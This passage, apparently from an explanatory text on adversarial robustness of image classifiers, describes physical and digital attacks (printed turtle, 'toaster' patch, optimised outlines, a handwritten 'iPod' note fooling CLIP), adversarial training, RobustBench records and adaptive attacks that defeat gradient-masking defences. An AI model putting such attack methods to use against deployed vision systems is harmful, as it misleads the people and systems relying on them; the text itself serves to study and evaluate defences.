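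For a solid object, the program changes the surface colours but not the shape. The researchers first tried 200 combinations, each pairing a simulated object with a wrong label, and the classifier returned the chosen label in 83.4% of the simulated views. They then had two objects 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each from many angles.

| Object | Chosen label | Gets the chosen label | Gets another wrong label | Gets the right label |
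|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled photographs of the unaltered prints correctly every time. The results are strong because viewing an object from many sides should give a classifier more chances to get it right, but they come from only two objects and one network, Inception v3, whose weights the researchers used. Fooling a classifier reliably from a wider range of views generally requires a larger, more noticeable change to the surface.

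### A sticker labelled "toaster"

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used the same averaging method to design a deliberately conspicuous round sticker. They averaged over many background photographs as well as positions, sizes and angles, so the finished patch does not depend on what else is in the picture. In their demonstration, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put the printed sticker beside the banana, the model labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

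The banana is still in full view, and the network may still respond to it. Suppose the score for "banana" stays at 8 while the sticker raises the score for "toaster" from 3 to 13. If only these two labels count, the usual conversion to probabilities now gives "toaster" 99.3%. The probability of "banana" falls from 99.3% to 0.7%, although its score has not changed.

Brown and colleagues believe that the patch exploits this competition. An ImageNet photograph has one correct label even if it shows several things, so training teaches a network to pick out the most prominent one, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) likewise attributes the patch's success partly to the one-label rule. A system that outlines and labels each object separately might report both a banana and a toaster, though "toaster" would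 still be wrong, since people see no toaster on the sticker. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in at the same size, fooled the networks much less often, so the patch does more than add an object to the scene.

The patch's success depends on its size and on the classifier. The researchers tested each size on 400 photographs, placing the patch at random, and found that a patch that works everywhere has to cover much more of the picture than a change designed for one photograph. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app they had not used to design it, but only when it filled a large part of the image. They recommend keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright.

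### Outlines without texture

An attacker can also leave colour and texture out and change only an outline. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, describe an outline as the path of a moving point,

z(t) = the sum of cₖe^(ikt) for k from −K to K,

as t runs from 0 to 2π. Each term moves the point round a circle, k times in all, and the size of cₖ sets that circle's radius. If c₁ is the only term other than the centre c₀, the path is a circle. Adding a term that goes round three times in the opposite direction, with a ninth of the radius, can turn it into a square with rounded corners. Larger values of K allow finer detail.

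The researchers converted these outlines into pictures using a formula that lets a program calculate how each coefficient affects the classifier's scores. The program then adjusted the coefficients until the classifier gave a plain shape on a black background a chosen ImageNet label. They tried this for all 1,000 labels on seven networks, including two vision transformers. With K above 20, the success rate was above 96% for most networks and about 90% for one transformer. For "ice bear", ImageNet's name for a polar bear, confidence rose from 1% at K = 5 to 99% at K = 25.

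It is unclear how many of these answers are errors, because the study did not test how people would name the shapes. The shape for "tench", a fish, looks like a fish, and a person might accept the label. The "golden retriever" shape is more abstract, although its outline suggests ears and paws. As with the patterns evolved by Nguyen and colleagues, a high success rate shows that the network gives the shapes the intended labels, but only a test with people could show that they would reject those labels.

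A second experiment has a clearer right answer. The program placed a white shape over part of a person in a photograph and adjusted its outline until an object detector missed the person, though much of them was still visible. In one example, a rectangle, an ellipse, a triangle and a star of similar area left the detector's confidence at 93% to 95%, while the optimised shape reduced it to 15.9%. So the outline mattered, not just how much of the person it covered. The method also worked to varying degrees on three detectors and a set of 140 photographs. Wang and colleagues expect changes in lighting to affect outlines less than coloured patches, but these tests were entirely digital.

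### Models that take images and text

Models trained on pictures together with text can mislabel an object because of words in the picture, an error that an ordinary classifier has little opportunity to make. In a demonstration published in 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled the photograph "iPod". Such a model turns the picture and each candidate label into lists of numbers and chooses the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. It learned to do this from captioned pictures, in which visible words often name the thing shown, as on a cereal box. Written words are therefore usually a good clue, but people who read the note also know that a label can be wrong.

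The apple is a single striking example, so it doesn't show how often classifiers make this mistake. Like the toaster sticker, it also depends on the model choosing among fixed labels. A model that answers in sentences could describe an apple with a note on it, but only a test can show whether it does so reliably.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on pictures of 51 kinds of object, shown upright and rotated in three dimensions, with no background. The 24 people, five vision networks and seven models that accept images and text chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

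Nearly all the people and models identified the upright objects correctly. On the rotated ones, people with unlimited time scored 98.9%, while the best of the vision networks scored 70.1%. The GPT-4 and Claude models and SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, also did much worse on the rotated objects. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, almost the same as people, so models that take both images and text can do well or badly on this test. The researchers left out a few pictures that Gemini declined to process.

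Nearly half of the rotated pictures were chosen because another network, EfficientNet, mislabelled them, which could have made the test unfair to networks. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, people were still nearly perfect and the best vision network scored 82%. When people saw a picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell closer to the networks' accuracy, but people and networks made different mistakes.

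These were mostly ordinary recognition failures, not attacks. The researchers did not search for the worst possible angle, and EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random poses. Similarly, if a car's software fails to recognise a lorry lying on its side, nobody has altered the lorry to mislead it. The turtle, the sticker and the printed photographs were deliberate attacks, but researchers carried them out as experiments, and none of those papers documents harm to anyone outside the laboratory.

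Several generations of models have followed the 2024 ones, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to current error rates. Gemini's result shows that the difficulty with unusual angles can largely disappear. This fits the finding by Burgert and colleagues (2025), described earlier, that CLIP came close to people on shuffled and smoothed photographs. But the vision transformers that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 were still sensitive to outlines designed by a program.

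For most of the other changes, the figures come from older image-only networks. The colour test used VGG16, the position test used convolutional networks, and the turtle and printed photographs were made to fool Inception v3. For one-pixel changes, Morshed and colleagues confirm that this gap in the evidence remained in studies published up to February 2026. Success with one kind of visible change has so far been a poor guide to success with another, so a model that recognises a rotated chair as well as people do may still be fooled by a recoloured ship or a printed sticker.

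## Can a classifier be trained to resist these changes?

Training can make a classifier much more resistant to small changes of a specified kind, though not immune to them, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In the main method, adversarial training, pictures are altered throughout training to fool the classifier, which is then trained to label them correctly. On CIFAR10, the best classifier on the standard leaderboard labels 75% of test photographs correctly when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps. Most other defences did well in their inventors' tests but failed against attacks designed for them.

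### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss after an attacker has altered each picture as harmfully as the budget allows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a problem with two levels:

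min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ is the list of weights, y is the right label and E is the average over pictures. The attacker solves the maximum by choosing δ while the weights stay fixed. The training program solves the minimum by choosing the weights. With the settings Bartoldson and colleagues used for CIFAR10, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of one or two thousand photographs and their labels.
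2. Keep the weights fixed and run ten steps of projected gradient descent on each photograph. Each step moves the pixel values by 2/255, and no value may end up more than 8/255 from its original.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered photographs, using the original labels. Their loss also has a term for the unaltered photographs, to balance the two kinds of accuracy.
4. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then go on to the next batch.

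The program has to repeat the attack at every training step, because a change that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Each step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A one-step attack would take less, but *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) notes that training on it does not protect well against more complex attacks. Even a ten-step attack may miss the worst change, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the classifier is robust.

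The tilted circle detector shows why making a classifier resistant can reduce its accuracy. In the version where the faint pattern v helped to predict the label, the most accurate detector gave roundness a weight of 1 and v a weight of 2,000, and labelled 98.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. But an attack with an L2 budget of 0.01 lowers its score by 0.01 times the Euclidean length of the weights, which is enough to make it mislabel almost every circle.

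We can instead choose the weights that give the highest accuracy under this attack. Each unit of weight on v adds 0.002 to the average circle's score, but as the weight grows, the attack soon subtracts almost 0.01 per unit. The best weight on v therefore falls from 2,000 to about 0.2. The detector now labels 83.9% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with practically none before. But it labels only 84.1% of ordinary pictures correctly, because it barely uses v, which did predict the label.

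### Other norms and other budgets

A classifier trained against one kind of change may be easy to fool with another. For example, suppose two linear circle detectors both have weights with a Euclidean length of 1, but one spreads its weight over all 10,000 pixels and the other uses only 100 of them. Both give the same mid-grey picture a score of −0.5, and the threshold is 0.

| Smallest change that alters the label | 10,000 weights of ±0.01 | 100 weights of ±0.1 |
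|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| L0 | 100 pixels | 10 pixels |

The detector with 100 weights is ten times harder to fool when changes are measured by L∞, and ten times easier when they are measured by L0. Training against L∞ changes favours this detector because the amount an L∞ attacker can shift a detector's output grows with the sum of its absolute weights.

The usual budgets for CIFAR10 differ in the same way. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values change by 0.031, which adds up to an L2 distance of 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 is much smaller, but it lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, sixteen times the L∞ limit. No training attack under the L∞ budget produces such a picture.

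How well a network resists kinds of attack it wasn't trained on also depends on its design. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks against L∞ attacks and used convolutions in the first layers instead of cutting the picture into patches. This improved robustness to L∞ attacks, and improved robustness to other kinds of attack even more. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, attacks ten defended CIFAR10 networks under L∞, L2 and L1 budgets (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes), because a test in a single norm can miss a network's worst failures. Recolouring and rotation lie outside all these budgets, and as we saw, both fooled networks trained to resist small pixel changes.

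Robust accuracy also falls as the budget grows within the same norm. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives results for a small network design with ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR10. Its robust accuracy was 47% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, which is close to the 10% that guessing would give.

### The best results so far

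RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks mentioned earlier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 networks with undefended ones. The table lists the most robust network in each category, and its last column gives the highest accuracy of any undefended network. CIFAR100's photographs are the same size as CIFAR10's and are sorted into 100 classes.

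| Dataset | Norm and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best undefended accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR100 | L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR10 one, so the two robust accuracies are not directly comparable. The last column also overstates how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because the best undefended networks use different designs and sometimes far more training data. When Bunzel compared each ImageNet network with an undefended one of the same design, the average gap in ordinary accuracy shrank from 17.9 to 8.5 percentage points. On CIFAR10 under L∞, the average gap was 7.9 points for the 41 networks with an exact match.

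All four leaders date from 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer networks. The ImageNet figure is probably not the highest published. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the earlier L∞ record by 11.4 percentage points with a giant vision transformer trained on a very large collection of web images.

### Would more computing power be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out why CIFAR10 was still unsolved in 2024. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million computer-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR10. They then fitted formulas to the results, the simplest of which has the form

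loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. Their full version lets B and E depend on the quality of the generated pictures. Larger networks and more pictures shrink the first two terms, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, the formula levels off near 90% for an L∞ budget of 8/255, even if the generated pictures are perfect.

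The formula helped the researchers divide their computing power between network size and data. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about three percentage points above the previous record, and 93.68% on unaltered photographs. Training it took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. That estimate extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion, so I trust the conclusion that scaling alone is impractical more than the exact accuracy at which progress would level off.

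They also checked whether people could do better than 90%. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs. Three team members labelled the altered versions of these and got about 64% right on average. If people labelled all the other altered photographs correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the plateau. The researchers judged 727 of the altered photographs invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. For 39% of the invalid ones, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. Excluding the invalid photographs raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

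Three colleagues are a very small sample, and nobody checked that people would get the other 7,371 photographs right. But the invalid photographs show that the benchmark counts a network as wrong for changing its label even when the alteration has turned the horse into something else. Tramèr and colleagues found the same conflict with invariance errors in handwritten digits.

Progress on the CIFAR10 leaderboard has been slow since then. Amini and colleagues added a filter before each nonlinear step of the same 73.71% network, without retraining it. When a value is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average. If a value averages 2 and the filter's range is 0.25, everything from 1.75 to 2.25 becomes 2, so an attacker's changes within that range disappear. Robust accuracy rose to 75.28%, the current record, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

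The filter's output is constant inside that range, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this hides gradients from an attacker. They report that robustness also improved against attacks that do not use gradients, and that attacks designed for the filter lowered the score only slightly. Hidden gradients have inflated the scores of many other defences, so the extra 1.57 points deserve more caution than the 73.71% they add to.

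In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four adversarially trained ImageNet networks with people. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two of the networks confidently labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures, with no time limit.

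Each picture was made to get different labels from two of the four robust networks. People chose between those two labels, so agreeing with one network meant disagreeing with the other, and the average agreement had to be 50%. Each network agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, so none of the four was much closer to people than the others. A fairer test involved 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

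### Defences that hide the gradient

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is bad, and robust accuracy is high in both cases. The most common reason for mistaking a bad attack for a robust classifier is gradient masking, which occurs when a defence changes the gradient so that following it no longer leads towards the nearest adversarial examples.

Such a defence is easy to build for the linear circle detector by rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth before calculating the score. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never affects the score, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. A tester who relies on that attack would report near-perfect robustness.

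An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the perturbation for the plain detector and submit the altered image to the defended one. With weights of ±0.01, this moves every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign. If the grey values are evenly spread, about a tenth of the 10,000 pixels cross a rounding point, and each of these changes by 0.1 after rounding. The score rises by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0, the same as without the defence.

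An attack that takes the defence into account in this way is called adaptive. A defence that adds fresh random noise to the picture on every run needs a different adaptation, because the gradient points in a different direction each time. The attacker therefore averages the gradients from many runs. The turtle labelled "rifle" was designed in a similar way, by averaging over many views.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues write that defences supported only by tests have all been broken, except those based on adversarial training. They cite *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry had already observed that breaking a defence no longer seemed to require new ideas. A tester needs to apply the known techniques thoroughly until the defence breaks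 or the techniques run out. One defence in the 2020 paper, ME-Net, produced perturbations that people could interpret, which many took as a good sign, but adaptive attacks left it with low robustness on CIFAR10.

### A defence built from blurred copies

The same dispute arose again in 2024. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training and was partly inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye. The defence makes four copies of a CIFAR10 photograph, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds noise and small random shifts to each, and gives the network all four at once.

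The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes a network label a dog "car", the values in earlier layers still look mostly like those of a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the answers with a rule they call CrossMax:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
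2. From each label's scores, subtract that label's highest score across the layers.
3. For each label, take the median across the layers, or another middling value such as the third highest.

Suppose two layers each give "dog" a score of 5 and "car" a score of 3, but an attacker has changed a third layer's scores to 0 for "dog" and 20 for "car". Averaging gives (5 + 5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 3.3 for "dog" and (3 + 3 + 20) ÷ 3 = 8.7 for "car", so the classifier would answer "car". Under CrossMax, the "dog" scores become 0, 0 and −20, with a median of 0, and the "car" scores become −2, −2 and 0, with a median of −2. The classifier still answers "dog", because one extreme layer can't override the other two.

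Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR10 and 48% on CIFAR100 under AutoAttack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records. The researchers also found that attacks on the network tended to produce recognisable features of the target class, and proposed that a model with this property will also be robust.

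Zhang and colleagues tested the defence independently. The strongest versions were not public, so they trained their own networks with the released code and without adversarial training. They first plotted the loss around a picture and found many spikes, which disappeared when they switched off the randomness. They then altered the network so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claims.

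Their own attack added one adaptation at a time. The table gives the accuracy that remained on 100 test pictures, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack, L∞ budget 8/255 | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also calculated on a copy with plain averaging instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
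| Also averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also with a different loss and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR10 came from leaving out CrossMax while calculating the perturbation, the same trick that defeats the rounding circle detector. Robust networks often produce recognisable perturbations, but networks that aren't robust can produce them too, so the perturbations had been misleading evidence of robustness.

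The first version of the evaluation, from November 2024, reported robust accuracy near zero, but its attack contained an error. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's result rather than from the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255 instead of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version. They now save the altered pictures and check them against the originals with a separate program.

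Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of its network. The 13.8% is for a different network, so the two results are compatible, and both are far below 48%. Nobody in this exchange re-tested the versions with adversarial training, so the 78% and 51% remain unconfirmed.

Fort's other objection is that some successful attacks also change what people see. At a lecture, he showed an altered picture of a house that the network labelled "road" and an altered picture of the sea that it labelled "mountain", and the audience mostly agreed with the network. Two pictures and a short list of answers are weak evidence, but the observation fits the invalid photographs that Bartoldson and colleagues found at the same budget.

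### A guarantee from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids the contest between defenders and attackers by proving that no small change can alter the label. Zhang and colleagues list it with adversarial training and other provable methods as the established approaches to robustness. It takes an ordinary classifier, preferably one trained on noisy pictures, and puts its answers to a vote:

1. Make many copies of the picture, for example 1,000, and add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy.
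2. Let the classifier label every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. If p is above one half, the vote cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

We met almost the same formula as the distance to a flat boundary, but here the boundary may have any shape. Adding a perturbation δ to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We want to know how far the share labelled "circle" could fall. It falls most if the classifier says "circle" for exactly those copies that the move makes rarest, which are the ones furthest back from the direction of travel. These copies fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In that worst case, the share after the move is

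Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

For p = 0.99 and a move of length 0.5, the share is at least Φ(2.33 − 1) = 91%. This lower bound falls to one half at a length of 1.16, so another label could win only if the move were longer than that.

The guarantee covers the vote and not the underlying classifier, which may still be easy to fool. The guarantee is also slightly uncertain, because we can only estimate p from a sample. If all 1,000 copies get the label "circle", we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 1.91, and the classifier must run once per copy.

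A radius of 1.16 is small. In the circle detector's 10,000-pixel images, the guarantee covers turning one black pixel white, a distance of 1, but not two, a distance of 1.41. If the change is spread evenly, each pixel can change by about 0.0116, or three brightness steps. Moving a disc by 15 pixels changes the image by a distance of 42.2, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but heavier noise also hides the details that the classifier needs.

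A guaranteed label can still be wrong. The disc template from earlier gives a centred square a score of 0.82, which is above the threshold of 0.7, so it labels the square "circle". Noise with σ = 0.5 typically shifts this score by only 0.018, because the noise in 10,000 pixels mostly cancels out. Practically every noisy copy of the square therefore gets the label "circle", and 1,000 copies yield a valid guarantee that the label will stay "circle" within a radius of 1.23.

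The guaranteed radius of 1.23 is small compared with the distance of 22.6 between the square and the disc, so a better classifier could have that guarantee around both and still label the disc "circle" and the square "not a circle". It would have to learn the difference from its training pictures, because adding noise and counting votes cannot teach it.
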